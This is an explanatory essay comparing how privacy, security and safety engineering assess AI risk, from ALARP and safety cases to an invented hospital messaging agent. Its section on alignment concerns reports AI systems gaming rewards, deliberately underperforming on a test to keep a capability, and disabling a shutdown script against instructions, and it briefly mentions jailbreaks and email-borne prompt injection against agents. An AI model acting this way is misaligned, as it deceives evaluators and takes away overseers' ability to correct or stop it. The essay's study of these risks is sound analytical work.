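# How privacy, security and safety engineering professions each frame AI risk

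## What the three professions are and how they can be compared

AI risk assessment means identifying what harm an AI system might do, judging how likely and how bad that harm is, and deciding whether to use the system anyway. Much of this work falls to professions older than AI. Privacy professionals protect people against the misuse of information about them. Security professionals protect computers, data and organisations against attackers. Safety engineers keep aircraft, chemical plants, vehicles and medical equipment from hurting anyone. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, are somewhat separate from these professions. Their field has no professional certification, and they often call it "AI safety", which causes a good deal of confusion.

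### Who does the work and what they sign

Privacy staff usually work alongside the legal or compliance department. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who reports to top management. The officer advises on the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a document the law requires before high-risk processing of personal data. Security staff usually work alongside the IT department, under a chief information security officer. They decide which weaknesses to fix first and whether a system may connect to the network.

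Safety engineers tend to work closer to the design of the product. Their central document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that in flight control, the safety case supports the decision to grant authority to operate, for example to put an aeroplane into commercial service.

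In England's health service all three professions meet on one form. NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, revised in February 2026, apply when a hospital buys health software, AI tools included. The guidance gives examples of who should answer for each part:

| Part of the form | Accountable officer | Subject expert |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety | Chief clinical or nursing information officer, executive nurse or clinician | Clinical safety officer or engineer |
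| Data protection | Data protection officer | Information governance officer or manager |
| Technical security | Chief information security officer or chief technology officer | Technical architect or cyber security manager |

The meaning of a signature varies between rows. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the clinical safety officer may run hazard workshops, assess the evidence that each clinical risk has been mitigated or accepted, and review the hazard log and safety case report. The data protection officer's position is more awkward, because the form treats the officer as accountable, but under the GDPR the officer only advises and the legal duty stays with the organisation.

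One drawback of dividing the work like this is that assessments come to reflect the expertise of whichever team carries them out, as the trade association techUK warns in *Why AI assurance will continue to fail unless we start to think holistically*. It gives the example of a security breach that introduces bias into a system, creating a fairness problem that the security team was not looking for.

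### Why "AI safety" is not safety engineering

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces the phrase "AI safety" to mid-2000s discussions of hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence. Safety then meant protecting humanity from such machines. As ordinary AI products spread, some researchers stretched the phrase to cover disinformation, cyberattacks and much else. Bloomfield and Rushby now describe it as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms.

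Safety engineering has a narrower subject and a stricter method. Its practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reject the proposal that AI safety is a branch of this discipline. They grant that some technical alignment work fits, because research on badly specified rewards closely resembles hazard identification. But AI safety also includes work that uses no engineering method, such as theoretical arguments about which goals a very capable system would tend to acquire, and proposals to license the training of large models. They prefer to define the field by its purpose, as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, which includes research on bias and privacy.

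Safety engineers have a different complaint, about what is being assessed. They assess a system in a setting. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, never software separately. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the same principle to AI: design choices about the model alone cannot make a system safe, because the hazards depend on who uses it, where, and under what rules. In a position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby complain that attention is drifting from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, separates alignment from system safety altogether.

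Alignment researchers have a reasonable case for studying the model itself. They worry about what it will do in settings that nobody listed beforehand, and a general-purpose model has no single setting to assess. Habli (2025), writing as a safety engineer in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He acknowledges the difficulty of assessing a general-purpose model, but regards the lack of a defined purpose as a weakness in the product because it prevents engineers from producing concrete evidence before deployment.

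### Harm, evidence and acceptance

The three professions differ in how they define harm, what they count as evidence, and when they consider a risk acceptable.

Habli reports that safety engineers have traditionally understood harm as damage to people's physical health, followed by damage to property, and that psychological health and the environment are more recent additions. He takes discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy seriously but leaves open whether they belong under safety. Security professionals think first of harm to an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so they count a stolen password file as a failure even if the thief never uses it. For privacy professionals, the harm falls on the person the data describe, and it can happen without an attacker or a malfunction. For example, a hospital wrongs its patients if it reuses their appointment records to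 sell insurance.

An example from Lin and colleagues shows why evidence does not transfer easily between the professions. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message. Bob recomputes it, and if the numbers differ he knows that noise has corrupted the text. Any amount of testing on noisy lines will confirm that this works. But the checksum fails against Eve, who alters the message and computes a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The test results would therefore satisfy a safety engineer worried about noise, but a security engineer could not use them to judge whether the message is protected against Eve. A privacy professional would instead want records of why Alice holds the information in the message and whether she may send it to Bob.

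Safety engineers do not promise zero risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writers of safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so something can be safe and still carry tolerable risk. Habli insists that deciding which risks are acceptable is a social and not a technical matter, and that people must first settle who the risk has to be acceptable to and what other considerations apply. In security, an organisation's own managers commonly accept the remaining risk to its assets. Privacy law gives managers less freedom because some uses of personal data are unlawful however small the chance of harm.

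### Hazard, threat, vulnerability and risk

A *hazard* is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, even if nobody intends it. Habli's example is a car whose software misreads a "slow down" sign in fog.

A *threat* is a way someone or something could compromise an asset that a system should protect. For instance, a caller might pose as a doctor to obtain a password. The US standards institute NIST defines *cyber threat* broadly in its glossary to include any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system, so a flooded server room can qualify.

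A *vulnerability* is a weakness that makes it possible to carry out a threat. If the help desk resets passwords without ringing the doctor back, the caller will succeed. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* includes weak procedures and internal controls as well as faulty software.

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Suppose an infusion pump delivers a wrong dose once in 100,000 uses and a hospital uses its pumps 50,000 times a year. The hospital should expect one wrong dose every two years. How large that risk is depends mostly on the drug.

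The pump calculation works because pumps fail by chance. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, observe that an attacker who controls the route to a fault may be able to trigger it every time, even if chance would trigger it only once in a million times. They conclude that security calls for worst-case thinking in preference to probabilities. *The Notion of Security Risk*, a textbook chapter, goes further and holds that probability does not belong in the concept of security risk. Yet NIST includes likelihood in its definitions of risk, so the security profession does not agree on this point. When a safety engineer and a security engineer both call a risk "low", it is probably worth asking each of them what they mean.

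### Which way the harm runs

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety, which is about the harm a system may do to its environment, from security, which is about the harm the environment may do to the system. This is a good first approximation, but it doesn't hold in several cases.

A system and its environment can harm each other in the same event. For example, an attacker can take over a car (environment harms system), which then hits a pedestrian (system harms environment). Safety features such as emergency maintenance passwords can also let attackers in.

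Misuse is harder to classify. If a user talks a chatbot into writing malicious software, the chatbot is undamaged and the harm falls on others, so under the shorthand this is a safety matter. Lin and colleagues classify by intent, so they treat such a deliberate exploit as a security matter. But intent can be ambiguous, as with the people Qi and colleagues mention who feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Qi and colleagues also describe a dispute over jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Critics say that the bomb-making advice a jailbroken model gives is too naive to endanger anyone. A security specialist can reply that the system had to maintain the restriction and the attacker broke it.

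The two directions nearly merge in agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions as well as producing text. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email, and an agent that reads the email may carry it out. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) deals with this by treating security as one part of safety. Other proposed joint definitions relate the two differently, and the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) still found both terms inconsistently defined. Privacy has no obvious place in the shorthand. The hospital that uses its appointment records to sell insurance has not been attacked, and its system has done exactly what managers wanted.

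The problem is starker in Chinese, where one word, *anquan* (安全), means both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security, while leaving the names of existing laws and standards alone. He imagines a self-driving car whose safety case claims a remedy for every identified hazard. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and changes a threshold in the car's perception system. Zhao argues that if the review documents call all of this *anquan*, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was complete and never request a threat model, which describes who might attack and by what routes. He has no data on how real reviewers behave, but the mechanism is plausible. English speakers can also confuse the two. In February 2025 the British government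 renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress national security and criminal misuse, and kept the same initials.

### Five concerns from alignment research

Five concerns from alignment research make a useful test for the three professions, because none of the professions grew up with them.

*Misspecified objectives* are goals that people wrote down wrongly. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes an AI that learned a boat-racing game with the score as its reward. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

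*Misgeneralised goals* can arise even when the reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go to the end, and nothing in training had distinguished that goal from the intended one.

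*Deceptive behaviour under test* means that a system behaves differently, or hides what it can do, because of the test. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test and a document stating that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then did worse than they could. Good test results lose their value in such a case even though no outsider is attacking, much as Alice's checksum loses its value against Eve.

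*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Palisade Research, 2025) describes experiments in which OpenAI's o3 was told, while working through maths problems, that a script would soon switch off its computer. In some runs o3 disabled the script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

*Gradual loss of human influence* can happen without a dramatic event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes people handing over one decision after another to AI until they no longer steer their own institutions. Nobody can point to a completed case on that scale, but some small cases look like a beginning. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance. In colonoscopies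 done without AI, the share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI was introduced. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop.

### An illustrative hospital agent

The following hospital is invented, so that all three professions have the same system to assess.

A large hospital plans to use an AI agent that runs on a language model rented from an outside company. The agent will read patient records, including appointments, test results, prescriptions, doctors' notes and letters from other clinics. It will write and send 10,000 messages to patients a day, by text and through the hospital's app. Most will be reminders, instructions on how to prepare for a procedure, or notes about medication. The agent will also read the replies, move appointments when needed, and pass anything it cannot handle to a nurse. Nobody will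 read the messages before they go out. Doing so would take a large staff, because the agent will send about seven a minute around the clock. Each morning two employees will check 100 of the previous day's messages. Before it switches the agent on, the hospital wants separate opinions from its data protection officer, chief information security officer and clinical safety officer.

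## Safety engineering before machine learning: hazards, tolerable risk and the safety case, 1949 to 2012

The hospital's clinical safety officer will work from ideas much older than AI. Safety engineering emerged as a discipline around the Second World War, according to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022). Military operators had noticed that many of their losses came from avoidable flaws in the design of equipment and in the way people had to use it. The profession therefore came to see harm as a loss, such as a death or a wrecked aircraft, that begins with a hazard somebody could have found beforehand. This idea left open how much effort to spend on each hazard, a question that a court answered in Britain.

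### "Reasonably practicable"

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road (an underground passage that miners used to get about). *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), by the legal charity CASCAIDr, explains that this duty was absolute, except that an owner could escape liability by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach. The side of one such road collapsed and killed a miner called Edwards, and his widow sued. The Coal Board argued that shoring up every road in its mines would cost far too much, but it lost in the Court of Appeal in 1949.

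In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith reasoned that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes the duty only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk much the smaller. So the burden of proof falls on whoever is responsible for the risk, and a precaution is still compulsory even when the effort and expense somewhat outweigh the risk.

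British regulators turned this into a general principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law, gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't. HSE gives no formula for cases in between, though it allows costs to exceed benefits by more when the initial risk is larger. Whether a firm can afford the precaution makes no difference.

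Inspectors rarely do this arithmetic. They compare a firm's precautions with established good practice, assuming that whoever adopted the practice struck the right balance. A new technology may have no established good practice, in which case the firm itself must weigh the risk against the sacrifice from first principles.

### HSE's figures for tolerable risk

The word "tolerable" entered British safety policy through nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear stations. HSE did so in 1988 and extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). There it insists that tolerable does not mean acceptable. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and trust that somebody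 is controlling it properly.

The scheme has three bands. At the top are risks that HSE regards as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances such as a rescue. At the bottom are "broadly acceptable" risks, about as large as those people ignore in daily life. Risks in the middle band are tolerable if they are also ALARP. For deaths, HSE put numbers on the boundaries:

- A worker's risk of death should not exceed 1 in 1,000 a year.
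- For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year.
- Below 1 in a million a year, the risk to either group is broadly acceptable.
- An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

The last figure applies to an event and the others to one person's risk, so a hazard can meet one kind of limit and exceed the other. If a plant explodes once in 1,000 years and kills 100 of the 100,000 people living nearby, each resident's risk of being killed is only 1 in a million a year, but the explosion is five times as frequent as HSE would tolerate.

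These numbers are less scientific than they look. The 1 in 5,000 figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived beside a cluster of hazardous installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE then applied the figure to other major industrial sites, but warned that it might not suit burst dams or crowds in stadiums.

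HSE also admits that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". Construction workers in the late 1990s ran a risk of death of about 1 in 17,000 a year, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE presents the figures as guidelines for people with common sense, but companies still use them heavily. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, who work in the process industry, object to how companies use them.

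Public feeling can override a low estimate of risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure activity centres, even though the historical risk of death was low. HSE thought this was legitimate because society expects a very high standard of care from people who take children out on the water.

When analysts are very unsure how likely an event is, as they may be with technologies that have no accident statistics, HSE has them assume that it will happen and consider only the consequences. This is close to the worst-case thinking of security engineers, so the two professions differ less over unfamiliar risks than over infusion pumps.

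### The severity and likelihood matrix

The US military first issued a standard called MIL-STD-882 in 1969 because its weapons programmes needed a way to sort very large numbers of hazards. A history of the standard presented at NDIA, the US defence industry's association, shows that the first version had hazard levels but not the risk matrix for which the standard is best known. Matrices appeared in an appendix to the third version, and the fourth added rules on which levels of risk were acceptable.

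The edition of 2012, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), works as follows. An analyst identifies a hazard and the mishap it could lead to, then picks one of four severity categories. "Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Negligible" covers injuries that cost nobody a day's work and losses under $100,000. The analyst then picks a likelihood and reads off the level of risk:

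| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The risk level determines who may accept the risk, and higher levels require more senior officials. A representative of the people who will use the equipment must also agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. A project can therefore continue with a High risk if an official with the necessary authority formally accepts it.

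The standard also ranks remedies. The best is to remove the hazard by choosing a different design, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, protective devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. The standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone for critical or catastrophic hazards.

The matrix is so coarse that two catastrophic hazards can both be rated Serious when one is nearly a thousand times more likely than the other, because "remote" covers probabilities from one in a thousand down to one in a million in the standard's example figures. The rating also depends on whether the analyst considers a single item or a whole fleet, since the standard defines each likelihood separately for the two. A type of mishap may happen every year somewhere in an air force even though it will probably never happen to a particular aircraft.

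### What testing can prove

The matrix requires a likelihood, which a valve manufacturer can estimate by running many valves and counting the failures. The likelihood is harder to estimate when none of them fail.

If a device fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving *n* hours is e^(−λn). That chance is below 5% if λ is greater than ln(20)/n, which is almost exactly 3/n. A tester who has seen no failures in *n* hours can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 hours without a failure, this rules out only rates above about one failure in 333 hours.

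In civil aviation the usual target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. If one failure occurs along the way, the total rises to about 540,000 years. Running 1,000 copies side by side shortens the failure-free test to 340 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing alone cannot establish such figures for software.

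Even the achievable part of the calculation assumes that the test conditions match real use, that the device stays the same, and that it behaves in the test as it would outside it. Strictly speaking, a software update therefore sets the count back to zero. Nobody had reason to doubt the third assumption for a valve, but alignment researchers doubt it for AI systems, which they worry may behave deceptively under test.

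Software poses a further difficulty because its failures are systematic rather than random, a distinction Khlaaf (2023) draws in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Hardware parts fail at random when they wear out or are hit by radiation, and engineers know roughly how often this happens. Software instead fails because of a mistake in its design, and it will fail again whenever the same circumstances recur, until somebody changes the design.

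The Department of Defense therefore assesses software by how much control it has rather than by likelihood. The scale runs from software that acts on its own, with no possibility of anyone intervening, to software with no bearing on safety. The degree of control and the severity of the possible mishap together determine how much work the developers must do. For autonomous software that could kill someone, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they skip any of this, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and a manager must either fund the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

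### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard that first appeared between 1998 and 2000, applies similar thinking to industrial protection systems. A typical example is the electronics that close a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Each such safety function gets one of four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions that rarely act | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions that act continuously |
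|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The level depends on how much risk the function has to remove. If a vessel would burst once in ten years without protection, and the owner can tolerate only one burst in 50,000 years, the protection may fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which puts it at level 3.

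Engineers can calculate from the failure rates of the parts whether the hardware meets the target. For software, the standard prescribes how to build it. Its tables show how strongly it recommends methods such as coding standards, static analysis (checking code without running it) and mathematical proof at each level. They list the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" for level 2 and above.

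This is a sensible response to the limits of testing, though it substitutes evidence about how software was developed for evidence about how often it fails. Careful methods very probably reduce mistakes, but nobody has shown that the methods listed for level 4 produce software that fails less than once in 100 million hours, and judging by the 3/n calculation, nobody is likely to.

### The safety case after Piper Alpha and Nimrod

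On 6 July 1988 a gas leak on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, caused explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. The day shift had taken a pump out of service and removed its safety valve. The night shift didn't know the valve was missing, and started the pump when another one failed. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990. It criticised the platform's permit system for maintenance and the government's regulation of the industry. Inspectors had checked platforms against detailed rules, but nobody had to show that the whole installation was safe.

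Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case, similar to the documents that nuclear sites and large chemical plants already produced. The operator would have to identify the major hazards, explain how it controlled them, and show, for instance, that the crew could survive a fire long enough to escape. Regulations requiring this followed in 1992. Cullen meant the safety case primarily to help a company assure itself that its operations were safe, and secondarily to gain the regulator's approval.

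A good safety case is an argument with a visible structure. The top claim might be that workers can leave the platform before fire reaches them. Narrower claims support it, for example that the alarm can be heard everywhere and that the shelter withstands heat for two hours. Each of these rests on evidence such as a test report. A critic can then challenge a particular claim, which is difficult with a set of compliance certificates.

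The safety case approach failed with the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the fleet about a year earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The Ministry of Defence signed off the work anyway, with support from QinetiQ, its independent adviser. Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and saved the aircraft.

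He therefore blamed the execution more than the idea. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has been more critical. Her criticism, which fits Nimrod rather well, is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She argues that they would do better to look for ways in which it isn't.

Complaints about paperwork continue. A British government taskforce on nuclear regulation found in November 2025 that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). Its aim, as Nuclear Engineering International reported it, was almost the same as Cullen's 35 years earlier: safety cases should again be documents for the operator's own use, not "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

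The taskforce also thought that regulators were applying ALARP too cautiously. In March 2026 ministers told the UK Parliament that an expert panel would review how the nuclear industry interprets tolerable risk. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* notes a plan to define in legislation the term "grossly disproportionate", which Asquith left to judgment. But *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that clarified risk definitions were more than 90 days late. HSE said in 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles of its framework.

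### Therac-25 and the limits of component reliability

A safety case depends on a thorough search for hazards. The oldest systematic method still in wide use is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the late 1940s. Rismani and colleagues describe it as a divide-and-conquer approach. Analysts list what each part has to do and how it could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores and address the failures with the highest products first.

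In an infusion pump, a jammed motor might score 7 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 2 for detection because an alarm sounds, giving a product of 42. A worn valve that silently doubles the dose might score 9, 2 and 8, giving 144. The engineers would address the valve first, even though it fails less often.

FMEA works well when accidents begin with something breaking. The accidents involving the Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, are the standard example of ones that began differently. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six people, several of whom died.

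Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). In two cases at a Texas hospital, the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. If the correction came within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software missed it. The machine then fired the strong beam with no target in the way. An earlier model had a similar software fault, but separate hardware interlocks had stopped it from hurting anyone. The manufacturer left those interlocks out of the Therac-25.

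No part of the machine had worn out or broken. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. After an overdose in Ontario, the company suspected a faulty switch, redesigned that part of the machine, and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000, but more patients were hurt afterwards.

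Leveson's answer was a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which she set out at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). It treats safety as a problem of control and looks for dangerous commands, whether or not a part has failed. Rismani and colleagues divide it into four steps, which can be applied to the Therac-25:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is injury to a patient, and one hazard is a full-strength beam with no target in place.
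2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. The operator instructs the software, the software moves the turntable and fires the beam, and sensors and a screen report the results. The diagram can also include the hospital, the manufacturer and the regulator.
3. Go through every command and ask when it would be unsafe. It might be missing, wrong, or given at the wrong time. "Fire the beam" is unsafe if the turntable has not reached the position that the beam strength requires.
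4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about. The software might hold an out-of-date record of what the operator wants. The operator might see a cryptic error message and press the key to carry on, because the machine shows such messages many times a day.

Both explanations in the fourth step describe things that really happened. Such explanations are easier to find in hindsight, and STPA still depends on analysts who can imagine the right scenario. It also produces no probabilities, so analysts can't use it to determine whether a risk falls below HSE's limits. Many engineers therefore use it alongside FMEA. Its main attraction for AI is that it covers systems that cause harm while doing exactly what their designers specified, as can happen when an objective is misspecified.

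### Assessing the hospital agent

Suppose the hospital tests its messaging agent and finds a dangerous error in 1 message in 10,000, such as telling a patient to keep taking blood thinners before an operation when the surgeon wants them stopped. Such an error could kill, so its severity is catastrophic. If the clinical safety officer treats one message as the item, a chance of 1 in 10,000 is "remote" and the matrix rating is Serious. But the agent sends 10,000 messages a day, so the hospital should expect about one dangerous message every day. That is "frequent" in the fleet column, and the risk is High.

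The officer should use the second reading, because the hospital is responsible for all the messages. The planned morning check does little to help, because a sample of 100 gives the two employees only a 1% chance of seeing any particular dangerous message. On average, about 100 dangerous messages would go out before one appeared in the sample, and the patient would already have read that one.

The error rate also needs evidence. By the 3/n rule, the hospital must check 30,000 messages and find no dangerous error before it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Checking 100 messages a day, this would take 300 days, and the model's supplier may well update it in that time. To show that the agent sends less than one dangerous message a year, people would have to read about 11 million messages, or three years' output.

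HSE's figures give a milder picture. Most patients who receive a dangerous message will query it or come to no harm. If 1 in 1,000 such messages leads to a death, and the agent serves 200,000 patients, one patient will die about every three years. Each patient's own risk is then slightly under 2 in a million a year, near the bottom of the tolerable band. (Both assumptions are invented, and the first matters a great deal.)

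A tolerable risk still has to be ALARP. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in cost-benefit analysis, which would make it worth about £365,000 a year to prevent these deaths. Perhaps 500 of the daily messages contain anything about medicines or preparing for a procedure. Checking each of them for a minute before it went out would take a little over eight hours a day, so the hospital would need about two nurses in total, allowing for weekends and leave. They would cost less than £365,000 a year, so the hospital could hardly call the expense grossly disproportionate. The check would depend, though, on the nurses staying alert when 499 out of 500 messages are fine.

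It would be better still to change the design so that the agent could only copy doses and instructions word for word from the prescribing system, not write its own. This would remove one route to harm, but STPA identifies others. A reminder that was correct when the agent prepared it at seven in the morning might go out at nine, after a doctor had changed the prescription at eight. Or a patient might reply "I feel a bit odd since the new tablets", and the agent might move an appointment when it should have alerted a nurse. The control structure also lacks feedback, because the hospital gets no sign of a problem when a patient quietly follows a wrong instruction.

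The American standard's categories were written for software that controls hardware, but an agent that sends medical instructions without staff reading them first would most naturally count as autonomous. That category calls for analysis of the software's design and code, which the hospital can't carry out on a model it rents. Under the standard, the missing analysis alone would make the risk High. The clinical safety officer should refuse to approve the agent as planned. The officer could more reasonably approve one that sends appointment reminders by itself and leaves anything about medicines to fixed wording and a nurse.

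## Security before machine learning: adversaries, threat models and working exploits, 1972 to 2012

Security professionals plan for people who intend to cause harm, which the Therac-25's engineers did not have to do because nobody wanted the machine to injure patients. The security profession's idea of harm took shape in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers.

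### The malicious user

Until then, the Air Force had mostly protected its computers by locking the room and clearing every user of a machine to see everything on it. This stopped working when computers were shared, because a spy could now be a legitimate user with permission to write programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on behalf of a panel of experts that the designers of commercial systems had considered only a "benign environment". They had built controls to contain accidents, such as a faulty program overwriting somebody else's data. According to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, virtually no system of the time offered any protection against deliberate attempts to bypass those controls.

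The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks a list of the user's permissions every time a program tries to reach data or another program. It must be impossible to tamper with or bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell operating system that the Air Force used had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered far too large.

The panel also estimated what a malicious user would have to spend to break into a system, depending on what its owner had done:

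| What the owner does | Cost to the owner | Cost to break in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rebuilds parts of the system | $1.5 million to $2.5 million | $100,000 or more |
| Redesigns the system from scratch | $10 million | Blocked |

Repairing known flaws cost the owner half a million dollars and raised the attacker's costs by only $5,000. The bottom row was optimistic, because even three years later Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that nobody yet had a complete method for building a large general-purpose system without flaws.

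### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into three kinds. An intruder might read information, change it, or stop other people from using it. Security professionals now call the corresponding goals confidentiality, integrity and availability, and often refer to them as the triad.

Saltzer and Schroeder counted an act as a violation only if it was "unauthorized", meaning contrary to the wishes of the person who controls the information. A hospital that reuses its own appointment records to sell insurance commits no violation under this definition. Saltzer and Schroeder described privacy separately, as a socially defined ability to decide who receives information, and covered only the mechanisms that help to achieve it.

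As nobody could build systems without flaws, they offered eight principles for having fewer and less serious ones:

- **Economy of mechanism:** keep the design small enough to inspect.
- **Fail-safe defaults:** refuse access unless somebody has granted it.
- **Complete mediation:** check every access to every object.
- **Open design:** rely on secret keys and not on a secret design.
- **Separation of privilege:** require two keys where feasible, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes.
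- **Least privilege:** give each user and program only the access that the job needs.
- **Least common mechanism:** minimise the machinery that all users share.
- **Psychological acceptability:** make the protection easy to use correctly.

Their case for fail-safe defaults shows how they reasoned. If an administrator forgets to put a user on a list of permissions, the user complains and the administrator corrects the list, but probably nobody notices when someone is missing from a list of prohibitions.

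They were less sure about a ninth idea, the *work factor*, which compares the effort needed to defeat a protection with the attacker's resources. A person typing one password every five seconds would need 26 days to try all 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, while a computer trying a million a second would need less than half a second. But attackers often look for a programming mistake instead of trying every possibility, and nobody can reliably estimate how long finding one will take.

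### Building a threat model with STRIDE

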